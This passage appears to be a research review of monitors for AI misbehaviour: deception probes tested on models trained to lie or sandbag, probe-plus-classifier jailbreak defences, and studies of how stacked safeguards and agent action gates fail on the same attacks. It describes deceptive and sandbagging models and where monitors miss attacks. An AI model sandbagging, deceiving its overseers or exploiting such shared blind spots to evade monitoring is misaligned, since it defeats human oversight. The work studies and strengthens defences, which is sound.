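| Mistral, intent probe, layers 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
| Mistral, belief probe | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| Gemma, intent probe, layers 17–24 | 100% | 0% | 38% |
| Gemma, belief probe | 48.5% | 0% | 88% |

Both probes mostly missed the Fanatic, so combining them would have helped little. It is less clear that the Fanatic's beliefs caused the misses.

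The intent probe flagged the harmless original model more often than the Fanatic, so it was not a reliable detector of deception. The rates for individual layers of Mistral are all multiples of 25%, which would fit a test with only four prompts. The results also depend on which layers are used. In Mistral's last six layers, the intent probe flagged the Fanatic every time, but it usually flagged the original model too.

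The belief probe's result depended on how the justification was worded. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's own text with a hand-written justification that had much the same meaning, the probe flagged the Mistral version 100% of the time. If the probe had missed the Fanatic because of the Fanatic's beliefs, the new wording should have made little difference. The Fanatic's own text also scored 10 on average, on a scale where deceptive training answers average 0 and honest ones average 1. A score that extreme may mean only that the activations were unusual.

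Haralambiev also proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient probe can predict when a model will misbehave if the trigger is a pseudorandom function, whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key. The proof depends on the complexity of the trigger, not on what the model believes, so it would apply equally to a model that lies. Questions about weight, by contrast, are an easy trigger to recognize.

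An anomaly detector built on the original model's activations might do better on the Fanatic, and might catch it more easily than the Liar. On weight questions, the Fanatic's activations in Mistral's last layer were at a distance of 21.95 from the original model's, compared with 13.66 for the Liar's.

### One deception direction or many

Some early evidence suggested that a single direction might be enough to tell true statements from false ones across datasets. *How well do truth probes generalise?* tested about 1,500 truth probes on Llama 2 13B, using 18 datasets. On datasets they weren't trained on, 36% of the probes in the middle and later layers reached more than 80% of the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the new dataset. The best one reached 93%.

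But a shared direction may represent something other than truth or deception. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) studied deception and sycophancy using activations from models playing various characters. The main axis of variation separated harmful characters from harmless ones, and it classified several unseen datasets well without any labels. Probes for deception and sycophancy might therefore both detect that the model is playing a harmful character.

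Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, argue that deception takes several forms that need different probes. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the system prompts, facts, tokens and layer. The choice of system prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and no other factor explained more than 3%.

They then wrote prompts for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing and evasion, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. A probe with the standard prompts had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single probe reached 0.721. Choosing the best specialized probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but this choice used the test results. A fairer test used artificial datasets, each containing one known kind of deception. The probe for that kind of deception beat the standard one on 12 of the 16 datasets and ranked among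 the top three specialized probes on eight, compared with about three expected by chance.

However, the 16 probes' scores fell into four groups, so the probes were not 16 independent monitors. Six of them, including the probes for evasion, forgery and white lies, had an average correlation of 0.85 with one another. Two other groups had average correlations of 0.53 and 0.59, and the fourth contained only the probe for counterfeiting. These correlations cover honest and deceptive answers together, so they don't show how often the probes miss the same lie.

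Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect a few kinds of deceptive intent. The importance of the system prompts is consistent with this, but the probes could instead be detecting traces of the prompts' wording, since only the prompt differs between the honest and deceptive training examples.

*Telling FIBS* provides stronger evidence that probes can detect more than text. Its probes were trained on 152,980 transcripts in 28 families, including conversations, games and tasks with software tools. One test used two models that both deny having a particular hidden goal, though one of them has it. The researchers removed the written reasoning so that the text didn't reveal which model was lying. A probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies and flagging 3% of the honest denials.

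Further tests compared each model's false denials of its own goal with its honest denials of other goals. Seven of the eight models came from Cooney and colleagues. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight, so a lack of information in the activations does not fully explain the earlier study's weak results. However, the new tests included only lies that a monitor of the model's written reasoning had also flagged. This makes the labels more reliable but leaves out any lies that both monitors would miss.

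The probes worked less well when it was unclear what the model "believed". For a model trained to sandbag on mathematics, AUROC was 0.63, but it rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the hidden behavior. Another model secretly promoted a cloud provider, but only to enterprise customers. Its probe caught 94% of false denials to those customers but only 2% of the same denials to free users. The researchers suggest that the character the model plays for free users may not "believe" it has the goal. That would make the character closer to the Fanatic than to the Liar, and other belief-based probes might miss its denials too.

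More complex probes helped only in some cases. In a test of hidden sabotage by Kimi K3, a probe that combined information across tokens and layers had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.89 for a set of linear probes. On the other large models, the AUROCs of all four probe designs were within 0.05 of each other. If detecting different forms of deception always required different directions, the linear probes would probably do worse more consistently.

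The probes may also pick up some of the same information as the model's own output. The researchers asked the eight models with hidden goals "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities of the two possible replies. This score had a median AUROC of 0.913, and the most complex probe had 0.908. The similar medians give no reason to assume that the two methods catch different lies, though they may.

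### A sandbagging audit with opposite results

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested deception probes on models that other researchers had deliberately made hard to classify. One team fine-tuned five models, two of which, Cedar and Oak, underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had to find the sandbagging models without knowing the password.

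Deception probes worked on Cedar. Cedar's probe scores were high on many tests and fell when the password restored its full ability. This difference remained after accounting for whether its answers were correct. But the second team didn't trust the probes enough to act on them and at first missed Cedar.

The scores were no higher when Oak was sandbagging than when it had the password. The first team had also trained Oak, and a harmless model called Baobab, to use double negatives and repeat the options in multiple-choice questions, and these habits caused many false alarms.

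After the game, the researchers trained probes on examples of sandbagging instead of general dishonesty. The new probes gave Cedar raised scores on two tasks but not on a third where it was also sandbagging. They missed Oak completely, as the general dishonesty probes had.

Both probes would be expected to fail on Oak if they relied on a cue that Oak lacked. They could share such a cue because the training examples for both came from instructions to behave badly. But Oak's unusual habits may have disrupted both probes, or Oak may have learned to underperform without representing it as deception. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge this last possibility for both sandbaggers. Oak and Cedar came from the same base model, so the choice of base model doesn't explain why the probes worked only on Cedar.

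### What the angle between two probes shows

Researchers often compare probes by calculating the cosine similarity of their weight vectors,

cosine = (w₁ · w₂) / (‖w₁‖ × ‖w₂‖).

The cosine between two probes' weight vectors is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In the example with three entries, the deception and sandbagging probes have a cosine of 0.9. All of this similarity comes from the instructions in the training data. If neither training set contained those instructions, the weights would be (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the cosine would be 0. A high cosine can therefore be an artifact of how researchers built the training sets.

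A low cosine doesn't show that two probes are independent either. The correlation between their scores also depends on Σ, the covariance of the activations:

correlation = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ × w₂ᵀΣw₂).

Two probes can point in different directions and still respond to the same cue. Suppose one probe uses only the first entry of an activation vector and another uses only the second, so the cosine between them is zero. If a cue in the text raises both entries, so that they correlate at 0.9 across cases, the probes' scores also correlate at 0.9.

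Cosines can be hard to interpret, as *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) shows. It compares lies that Llama 3.1 70B told on instruction with lies it told because the situation gave it a reason to. The directions for the two settings had a cosine of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission. Random directions would have a cosine of about 0.011 (1/√8192), because the model's activation vectors have 8,192 entries.

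A cosine of 0.52 is far above chance, but it means only 27% of one vector's squared length lies along the other. Even so, a probe trained on spontaneous lies detected instructed ones with an AUROC of 0.999. A probe trained on instructed lies detected spontaneous ones with an AUROC of 0.918, compared with 0.981 for a probe trained on spontaneous lies. The classifiers that had to name the type of deception transferred much less evenly. The one trained on instructed lies recognized only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions.

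At the last token of the prompt, before the model starts to answer, the cosines were only 0.05 and 0.01. But when Luikham took the direction for instructed fabrication from the same token, in slightly earlier layers, and added it to the model's activations on spontaneous prompts, the average fabrication score rose from 6 to 85 out of 100. The directions can therefore affect the same behavior despite the low cosines. Testing whether the model normally uses either direction would require removing it and checking whether the behavior changes.

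### Tests that would separate the explanations

The most direct test is to vary the behavior and the suspected cue independently. The table shows the results to expect from two probes under each explanation.

| Test case | Both probes detect the cue | Each probe detects its own behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Deception without the cue | Both miss it | Only the deception probe flags it |
| Sandbagging without the cue | Both miss it | Only the sandbagging probe flags it |
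| Harmless text with the cue | Both flag it | Neither flags it |

*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) checks whether sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions share a direction by training a probe on each kind and testing it on the other's data. If a probe transfers poorly, the two kinds probably differ, but good transfer is not enough to show that they share a direction, because the probe could be detecting a cue that both datasets contain.

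von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, went further and reversed the cues. They tested eight earlier probes for truth, lies or deception on three datasets in which the true answer goes with the opposite of what a probe might have learned to expect:

- **Compliance.** The model must add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The right answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, while the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it.
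- **Likelihood.** Earlier examples in the prompt reward false answers, so the model becomes more likely to give one.
- **Persona belief.** The prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, but it doesn't tell the model to say so.

A probe that detects truth should still rank the right answers as more truthful. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of these tests. Many also missed falsehoods told in character, such as those of a conspiracy theorist, especially when the true and false answers both followed the same character prompt. A new linear probe passed all three tests. Its training data combined simple facts with answers that conflict with instructions, so better training examples can remove at least some shared cues without a more complex probe design.

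A researcher could clarify the Fanatic's results in the same way, by running its exact justifications through the Liar and the original model and applying the belief probe to all three. If every model scored as "honest", the text would explain the scores. If only the Fanatic did, the cause would have to be something that training had changed inside it. To find out whether a second probe would help, the researcher would also need to count the harmful cases that lack the cue and that both probes miss.

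## A probe and a separate classifier that do differ

Two probes on the same model can fail together because they learned the same cue. A developer can reduce this risk by pairing a probe with a classifier that reads the conversation through a different network. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested such a pair at Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The pair stopped more jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) than two separate classifiers did, and it cost less to run. The probe's scores also agreed less with a classifier's than the two classifiers' scores did with each other. But the researchers did not report how many attacks both the probe and the classifier missed, so we don't know how much the two monitors' failures overlap.

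### Two monitors for one exchange

Both monitors screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They learn from synthetic conversations that Anthropic generates from a "constitution", a written set of rules about which content is allowed. Each monitor scores the user's prompt together with the model's answer, and updates the score as the model writes.

The probe reads the activations of the protected model, which was Claude Sonnet 4 in the main comparison. At each token, the probe joins the activations from all layers into one vector and computes a weighted sum as the score. One odd token could cause a false alarm, so training averages the scores over 16 consecutive tokens.

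Each training label applies to a whole exchange, although a harmful exchange may begin with a long harmless passage. The training loss therefore gives token t the weight

exp(zₜ) / Σ exp(zⱼ),

where zₜ is the averaged score at that token and the sum runs over all tokens in the exchange. A token with a score of 3 counts about 20 times as much as one with a score of 0. The probe can then give a harmless opening a low score without much penalty, but a single high score in a harmless exchange is costly. The probe missed more attacks when the researchers left out the averaging or the weighting, or used fewer layers.

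The separate classifier is a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model than Sonnet. For comparison, the researchers also used a smaller classifier based on an internal model about a third of the size.

A probe takes far less computation than either classifier. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running even the small Gemma 3 4B as a separate monitor would need 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many.

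### What averaging two scores does

The researchers combined two monitors by taking a weighted average of their scores,

combined score = α × z₁ + (1 − α) × z₂.

Suppose the threshold is 1, the probe scores an exchange 3, and the classifier scores it 0. With α = 0.5, the combined score is 1.5, so the system flags an exchange that the classifier alone would have missed. If the classifier had scored it −4, the combined score would be −0.5, and the system would miss an exchange that the probe alone would have flagged. Averaging therefore doesn't flag every exchange that either monitor would flag alone.

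Averaging two monitors' scores helps more when the scores are less correlated. Suppose that, for each monitor, the scores of harmless and harmful exchanges each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and harmful exchanges score 5 points higher on average. With a threshold that flags 0.1% of harmless exchanges, each monitor alone misses 2.8% of harmful ones. At the same flag rate, the average of the two scores misses 1.5% if they correlate at 0.8 within each group, and 0.2% if they correlate at 0.4.

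If the developer averages the two monitors' scores, a low correlation between them on harmless exchanges also helps, because the averaged scores vary less and the developer can lower the threshold. If the developer instead acts on a flag from either monitor, it is better for their false alarms to coincide.

### The comparison on red-team exchanges

The test used about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. None of these red-teamers had contributed to the classifiers' training data. The researchers set each threshold to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

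On its own, the probe let through about 1.4% of attacks, which was almost as good as the Haiku classifier and better than the smaller classifier. The average of the probe and the Haiku classifier let through the fewest attacks, substantially fewer than either did alone. Averaging the two classifiers gave only a modest improvement. The rank correlation between the probe and the Haiku classifier was also lower than that between the two classifiers, though the text of the paper doesn't give the values.

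The improvement from combining the probe with the classifier is better evidence that they capture complementary information than their low correlation is. Noise in the probe's scores could also produce a low correlation, but a very noisy probe would not perform almost as well as a fine-tuned classifier, and adding it would not have helped so much.

However, some of the probe's advantage as a partner probably came from being more accurate than the smaller classifier. In the bell-curve example, two equally good monitors whose scores correlate at 0.6 together miss 0.6% of harmful exchanges. Replacing one with a weaker monitor that misses 8% on its own raises that to 1.2%, even with the same correlation and the best weighting. A fairer comparison would pair the Haiku classifier with a second classifier as accurate as the probe.

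The researchers chose α, the weighting for each pair, to minimize successful attacks on the same exchanges they used for the test. A pair therefore always does at least as well on those exchanges as its better member, because α can give all the weight to one monitor. Choosing α this way could explain part of the modest gain from combining two classifiers. It matters less for the probe and the Haiku classifier, since equal weights worked almost as well.

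A more serious problem is that the correlation covers all the exchanges, not just the misses. According to the paper's caption, probes and classifiers "make more independent errors" than pairs of classifiers do. If the 1.4% refers to all 7,000 exchanges, the probe missed only about 100 of them, so the correlation mostly reflects how the monitors rank exchanges they handle correctly.

The choice of attacks may also have favored the probe. Anthropic's earlier systems used only external classifiers, so the red-teamers had probably been looking for weaknesses in that kind of monitor. Two classifiers would then tend to fail on the same exchanges, while a probe that nobody had attacked would seem unusually independent of them. In 2025, Anthropic tested low-compute monitors based on the model's own activations, partly on attacks aimed at other classifiers. Its researchers recommended adaptive red-teaming,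 in which attackers target the monitor itself, before fully trusting the results.

Finally, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did. It may respond partly to scientific subject matter, which would help it catch attacks that the classifiers miss but would also inconvenience scientists. Setting the threshold on general conversations would mostly hide this problem.

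### Where the difference could come from

The probe and the classifiers learned from the same distribution of exchanges, so a difference in training exchanges can't explain why the probe differs. The probe's labels were probabilities from another classifier, a version of Claude Sonnet 4 that Anthropic had fine-tuned for this task. One might expect these labels to make the probe behave more like a classifier.

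The probe may differ from the classifiers because it uses the activations of the model writing the answer, while each classifier is a separate network that processes the finished text. Anthropic argues in its research summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, that attackers can trick a model's final output more easily than they can manipulate its internal representations. The comparison fits this explanation but did not test it directly.

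The probe also differs from the classifiers in that it is linear, learned from about a quarter of the exchanges, and used labels from a different source. The researchers found that ordinary yes/no labels gave a probe of similar quality, but the two probes could still make different errors. A probe on the Haiku classifier's own activations would help separate these explanations. If its scores agreed closely with the Haiku classifier's, the choice of network would probably be the main cause of the disagreement. If they agreed no more than the original probe's did, the cause would more likely be the probe's design or training.

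To show how much protection the pair adds, the paper would need to report four counts for the harmful exchanges at fixed thresholds: how many both monitors caught, how many only the probe caught, how many only the classifier caught and how many both missed. The same counts for the two classifiers would show whether the probe's misses are more independent. The researchers could also choose α on half of the exchanges and test it on the rest.

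### The deployed cascade

Anthropic's production system protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a cascade of two monitors. A probe, which takes little compute, scores every exchange. If its score crosses a first threshold, a Haiku classifier, which needs more compute, also scores the exchange, and the system decides using 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

The researchers ran the system on production traffic throughout December 2025. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the system refused 0.05%, or roughly one in 110 of the escalated exchanges. The classifier can correct most of the probe's false alarms, but it can't catch attacks that the probe scores below the first threshold, because it never receives those exchanges. For example, if the probe fails to escalate 5 of 1,000 harmful exchanges and the combined score misses 10 of the rest, the cascade misses 15,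 and it would still miss the first 5 with a perfect classifier.

The table compares the system with three earlier ones. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Relative computation | Traffic refused | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
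| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

The cascade with a probe needs about 40 times less computation than the single exchange classifier. Attackers found one vulnerability in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the system itself, a more realistic test than the 7,000 recorded exchanges. The cascade has the lowest vulnerability rate of the four systems, about 0.005 per thousand queries.

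The rates are very uncertain, however, because red-teamers found so few vulnerabilities. If the cascade with a probe were as vulnerable as the cascade of two classifiers, red-teamers would find an average of 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and one or none about 48% of the time. Even if it were as vulnerable as the oldest system, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. The results are strong evidence that the probe saves computation, but they can't show that it made the system more robust.

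Some failures affect both monitors no matter how much their scores differ. Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could work as jailbreaks. A bug that keeps an exchange from reaching the monitors would defeat both.

### Results from other developers

In the Google cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested for detecting cyberattack requests, the probe has a larger role. Its score alone determines the classification when it is very high or very low, and a prompted Gemini model classifies the remaining requests. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash for about 8% of requests gave a lower weighted error than using either monitor alone, although the error bars were wide.

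The study doesn't report joint misses, but its separate miss rates put limits on them.

| Test set | Missed by the probe | Missed by Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Short requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Conversations with several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Automated red-teaming | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The number of cases that both monitors miss can't exceed the number that the better one misses. The probe must therefore have caught at least 72% of the known jailbreaks that Flash missed, and Flash must have caught at least 51% of the automated attacks that the probe missed. On short requests, the monitors had equal miss rates, so they may have missed exactly the same cases. A cascade would gain less than these minimums suggest, because Flash never reads attacks that the probe scores very low.

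Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, compared a probe with text classifiers at Reflection AI, a developer of open models. The probe carries information from token to token, so its score can reflect earlier parts of a conversation. At thresholds meant to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in long sessions with AI agents, while a prompted Kimi K3 model caught 72.7%, so the probe must have caught at least 74% of the passages that Kimi missed. The probe also flagged more harmless passages, 10.8% compared with 7.2%.

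The gap nearly disappeared when Alfano and colleagues counted whole sessions. The probe missed 5.9% of harmful sessions and Kimi missed 7.4%, so their misses could overlap almost completely or not at all. On isolated requests, all three text classifiers did slightly better than the probe at low false-alarm rates. These differences may come from training as much as from access to activations, because the probe learned from more than a million labeled passages while the text classifiers were general-purpose models with a prompt. Alfano and colleagues evaluated the monitors one at a time, so their results don't show how much combining them would improve detection.

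OpenAI uses more layers to monitor its own internal traffic. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. If each layer passes on only the cases it flags, the later layers can reduce false alarms but can't recover anything the probes miss.

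## Seven safeguards tested for failing together

Developers usually report each monitor's failure rate separately, which only sets limits on how often two of them fail together. Alotaibi and Ahmed measured joint failure directly in a stack of seven safeguards, two of which were probes. The safeguards often failed on the same harmful requests. But no pair of safeguards clearly overlapped more than two separate attacks did on a model with no safeguards, so the overlap may come mostly from the requests.

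### The stack

The safeguards protected two open models from 2023, Vicuna 7B and Llama 2 7B:

- **Likelihood filter:** blocks a prompt if a language model finds a passage in it very improbable.
- **Token-anomaly filter:** blocks a prompt if a simple statistic shows that its tokens are unusual.
- **Mid-layer probe:** a linear probe for harmful requests, on layer 16.
- **Early-layer probe:** the same kind of probe, on layer 8.
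- **Guard model:** a separate classifier with 8 billion parameters that checks both the prompt and the answer.
- **Refusal-priming prompt:** extra instructions that make the model readier to refuse.
- **Perturbation aggregator:** answers several slightly altered copies of the prompt and returns a refusal if most of the answers are refusals.

Only the two probes read the protected model's activations. The researchers set the thresholds of the filters and probes to flag about 1% of ordinary instructions from a separate dataset. Two automated attacks then tried to get harmful answers to 100 requests, and a language model graded the answers. The large attack made about 30 times as many attempts as the small one, and each ran three times. Unless noted otherwise, the results below are for the large attack on Vicuna, which refuses less readily than Llama 2.

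### Three questions about joint failure

Alotaibi and Ahmed argue that discussions of layered safeguards mix up three quantities:

- **Shared requests:** when an attack targets each safeguard separately, does it succeed on the same harmful requests?
- **Shared prompts:** when one prompt reaches two safeguards, do both of them fail?
- **The assembled stack:** how often does an attack on the whole stack succeed?

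The identity that gives the joint miss rate from φ applies to shared prompts. Testing on shared requests is easier, because each safeguard needs only its own attack, but it can give a completely different answer. The table shows an invented case with two safeguards, A and B.

| Request | A attacked alone | B attacked alone | Prompt that beat A, sent to B | Prompt that beat B, sent to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
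| 1 | Fails | Fails | Blocked | Blocked |
| 2 | Fails | Fails | Blocked | Blocked |
| 3 | Holds | Holds | No such prompt | No such prompt |
| 4 | Holds | Holds | No such prompt | No such prompt |

A and B fail on exactly the same requests, so φ over requests is 1. But each blocks every prompt that beat the other, so none of these prompts would get past both. Neither φ nor the table shows how well the two safeguards would work together, because an attacker facing both could look for a new prompt that passes both.

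### Two attacks on an unprotected model already agree

The attack works more easily on some requests than others, whatever safeguards are in place. To measure how much agreement this produces, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the attack three times on Vicuna without any safeguards. It succeeded on about 74% of requests. The φ correlation between successes in any two runs ranged from 0.564 to 0.658 and averaged 0.620. Little of the disagreement between runs came from the grading, since two sets of grades for the same answers correlated at 0.926.

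For the 15 pairs of safeguards that exclude the guard model, φ over requests ranged from 0.488 to 0.646, and ten pairs were below the baseline of 0.620. The two probes had the highest φ, but they exceeded the baseline by only 0.026, which is less than the spread of up to 0.094 among the baseline's three estimates. The 95% interval for a pair was typically 0.34 wide. After a human annotator relabeled many of the answers that were hard to grade, no pair exceeded the recalculated baseline. For the six pairs that include the guard model, φ ranged from 0.014 to 0.110, because the guard model failed too rarely for its failures to correlate strongly with those of other safeguards.

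The researchers also controlled for each request's difficulty, measured by how often the attack got the unprotected model to answer it. This lowered the average φ of the 15 pairs from 0.585 to 0.171, a drop of 71%. On Llama 2, where the attack succeeded on only about 15% of requests, the drop was 34%, so the importance of difficulty depends on the model.

Alotaibi and Ahmed still conclude that the safeguards fail together. The attack got past the mid-layer probe on 73% of requests and past the early-layer probe on 75%. If those successes were independent, it would have beaten both on 55% of requests, but it beat both on 67%. Their experiment can't attribute the joint failures to the way any two safeguards work. They had expected the cause to be the protected model, which all the safeguards surround. Testing that would require changing the model while keeping the safeguards fixed.

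The comparison with the baseline would also have had trouble detecting a shared mechanism. Because the attack is partly random, two attacks on the same safeguard don't succeed on exactly the same requests. For the mid-layer probe, φ between runs averaged 0.627, so a stack of two identical copies would be expected to score about 0.63, barely above the baseline. A pair that doesn't exceed the baseline may therefore have nothing in common except the difficulty of the requests, or it may be completely redundant.

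### Safeguards that changed almost nothing

Alotaibi and Ahmed built a shared set of prompts from the 800 final prompts of one round of attacks, which had targeted each of the seven safeguards and the unprotected model. They sent every prompt to all eight.

| Safeguard | Prompts blocked, out of 800 | φ with the unprotected model | Prompts that got a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 73.5% |
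| Likelihood filter | 0 | 1.000 | 73.5% |
| Early-layer probe | 0 | 1.000 | 73.5% |
| Token-anomaly filter | 7 | 0.981 | 72.8% |
| Mid-layer probe | 30 | 0.942 | 71.1% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 0 | 0.645 | 71.3% |
| Perturbation aggregator | 0 | 0.440 | 57.0% |
| Guard model | 786 | 0.071 | 1.4% |

The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe have a φ of 1.000 with each other because neither blocked anything and both passed on the model's own answers. Without results for the unprotected model, a researcher might have taken this for a perfectly shared blind spot and concluded that a text filter and a probe detect the same thing.

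This also explains much of the result for shared requests. Four of the safeguards hardly affected these prompts, so comparing any two of these four is much like comparing two attacks on the unprotected model. Their six pairs have an average φ of 0.61, almost the same as the baseline. The two probes' first place among the pairs is therefore very weak evidence about whether probes share blind spots.

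A safeguard can block many prompts without giving much protection. On Llama 2, the mid-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but its φ with the unprotected model was 0.965. Most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. The token-anomaly filter blocked only 295, but its φ was 0.520, so it stopped more of the prompts that would have worked.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested what the probes had learned. The mid-layer probe separated harmful requests from matching harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.933 and blocked 89 of 100 harmful requests in their plain form. It blocked none of the 300 final prompts from the attacks that targeted it. The early-layer probe separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC of only 0.643, but separated two harmless datasets from each other with an AUROC of 0.866. This probe had apparently learned to recognize a text's topic or source more than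 its harmfulness.

The mid-layer probe was also sensitive to the source of a text, separating the same two harmless datasets with an AUROC of 0.792. A threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary instructions led to refusals of 26% of the harmless requests matched to the harmful ones. If the two probes do share a signal, part of it could be a difference between datasets.

### The assembled stack performs worse than its parts suggest

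A developer who has tested each safeguard separately might estimate the strength of a stack of them by counting the requests on which they all failed. The table compares this composed estimate with the success rate of an attack on the assembled stack.

| Stack | Composed estimate | Measured | Strongest member alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
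| Two probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Likelihood and token-anomaly filters | 65% | 72% | 72% |
| Mid-layer probe and refusal priming | 67% | 76% | 73% |
| Token-anomaly filter and aggregator | 59% | 66% | 65% |

With all seven safeguards, too few attacks succeeded for the comparison to detect a difference. In the other five stacks, the measured attack success rate was 7 to 10 percentage points higher than the composed estimate. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone. The six-member stack beat its strongest member by 7 points, instead of the 17 that the composed estimate implied.

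Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between safeguards. For some of the pairs, though, the randomness of the attack is enough to explain it. Suppose two safeguards do nothing. The attack beats each of them on 74% of requests, and its successes in the two runs correlate at 0.62. By the identity for joint misses, it succeeds in both runs on

0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 67%

of requests. The composed estimate would credit two useless safeguards with 7 points of protection, because it counts a request as protected whenever the attack happened to fail in one of the runs. This is close to the gap for the two probes and for the two filters. The practical advice is the same either way, since composed estimates make a stack look better than it is.

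On Llama 2, the stack of six safeguards let through 6.3% of requests, compared with a composed estimate of 1.3%. The strongest safeguard alone let through 5.3%. An earlier version of the study found the opposite on Vicuna, where the composed estimate was 19% but the attack, in a single run, never found a prompt that passed all six safeguards. That result could reflect a weak attack as easily as a strong stack. The earlier version also set its thresholds on the same harmless prompts it used in the test, which made the token-anomaly filter look much stronger than it was.

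The composed estimate was even further off for false refusals. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested 100 harmless requests, of which the unprotected Vicuna refused 8%. When they tested each safeguard separately, at least one led to a refusal for 60% of the requests, which was the composed estimate. Independent refusals would have given 81%, so the safeguards mostly caused refusals of the same requests. But the assembled stack refused 83%, including 23 requests that Vicuna answered with each safeguard alone. On another 400 harmless requests, chosen to provoke unnecessary refusals, the composed estimate was 90% and the stack refused all but two.

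Interactions between the safeguards are a better explanation, because the harmless requests involved no attack and the gap was identical in all three runs. The refusal-priming prompt and the aggregator both change what the model generates, so together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone. These changes may also alter the activations that the probes read. Testing each safeguard separately can't detect either effect.

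### A strong member that depended on the attack

Against the large attack, the guard model did nearly all of the work. Against the small attack, it did not.

| Safeguard | Large attack succeeds | Small attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% |
| Likelihood filter | 72% | 24% |
| Token-anomaly filter | 74% | 24% |
| Mid-layer probe | 73% | 21% |
| Early-layer probe | 75% | 21% |
| Refusal-priming prompt | 75% | 7% |
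| Perturbation aggregator | 65% | 19% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% |

The guard model let through six times as many requests under the small attack as under the large one, even though the small attack made far fewer attempts. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that 81% of the small attack's attempts failed. But 78% failed against the unprotected model, so the guard model may have added very little. It may have helped more than this difference suggests, since attacks on a protected model started from prompts already found by attacking the unprotected model. The refusal-priming prompt did best against the small attack, though it seemed to be useless against the large one.

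A developer who tested only the large attack would keep the guard model and discard the refusal-priming prompt, while one who tested only the small attack might do the reverse. The 2% success rate for the full stack comes from the large attack, so it too may apply only to that attack.

The finding about pairs was more stable. Under the small attack, the baseline φ was 0.296, and again no pair clearly exceeded it. But most of the safeguards did little against this attack too, so the agreement between the two attacks is weaker evidence than it seems.

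### Hand-written rules and model judges

Testing the seven safeguards doesn't show whether monitors that work very differently, and that do catch things, would fail on different cases. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested this with gates that check each of an AI agent's actions before the agent carries it out, including deleting files, running commands and sending data over a network.

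One gate was a set of hand-written rules from *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026), which search an action's text for known dangerous patterns. The other four were language models acting as judges, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Every gate could allow an action, allow it with a warning, block it or send it to a person for review. Yang ran all five on the same 1,119 actions, 560 of which were dangerous enough to block. This test measures how often the gates fail on the same actions, but nobody adapted the dangerous actions to get past them.

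The judges often missed the same actions. For example, the Haiku and Opus judges each missed 59 of the 560 actions, and 29 of these were the same. If their misses had been independent, they would have shared about six. The rules missed 75 actions, and Haiku missed nine of those too, close to the eight expected by chance.

Yang expresses the overlap as an equivalent number of independent layers,

equivalent layers = log(joint miss rate) / average log(individual miss rate).

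If two gates each miss 10% of dangerous actions, they count as 2 layers when they jointly miss 1%, as 1.3 when they jointly miss 5%, and as 1 when they miss exactly the same actions. In the next table, sending an action for review counts as a miss, which is a stricter count than in the example above. The table also includes a fifth judge, from DeepSeek, which Yang tested on 431 of the dangerous actions.

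| Pair | φ between misses | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the four main judges | 0.33 to 0.60 | 1.22 to 1.44 |
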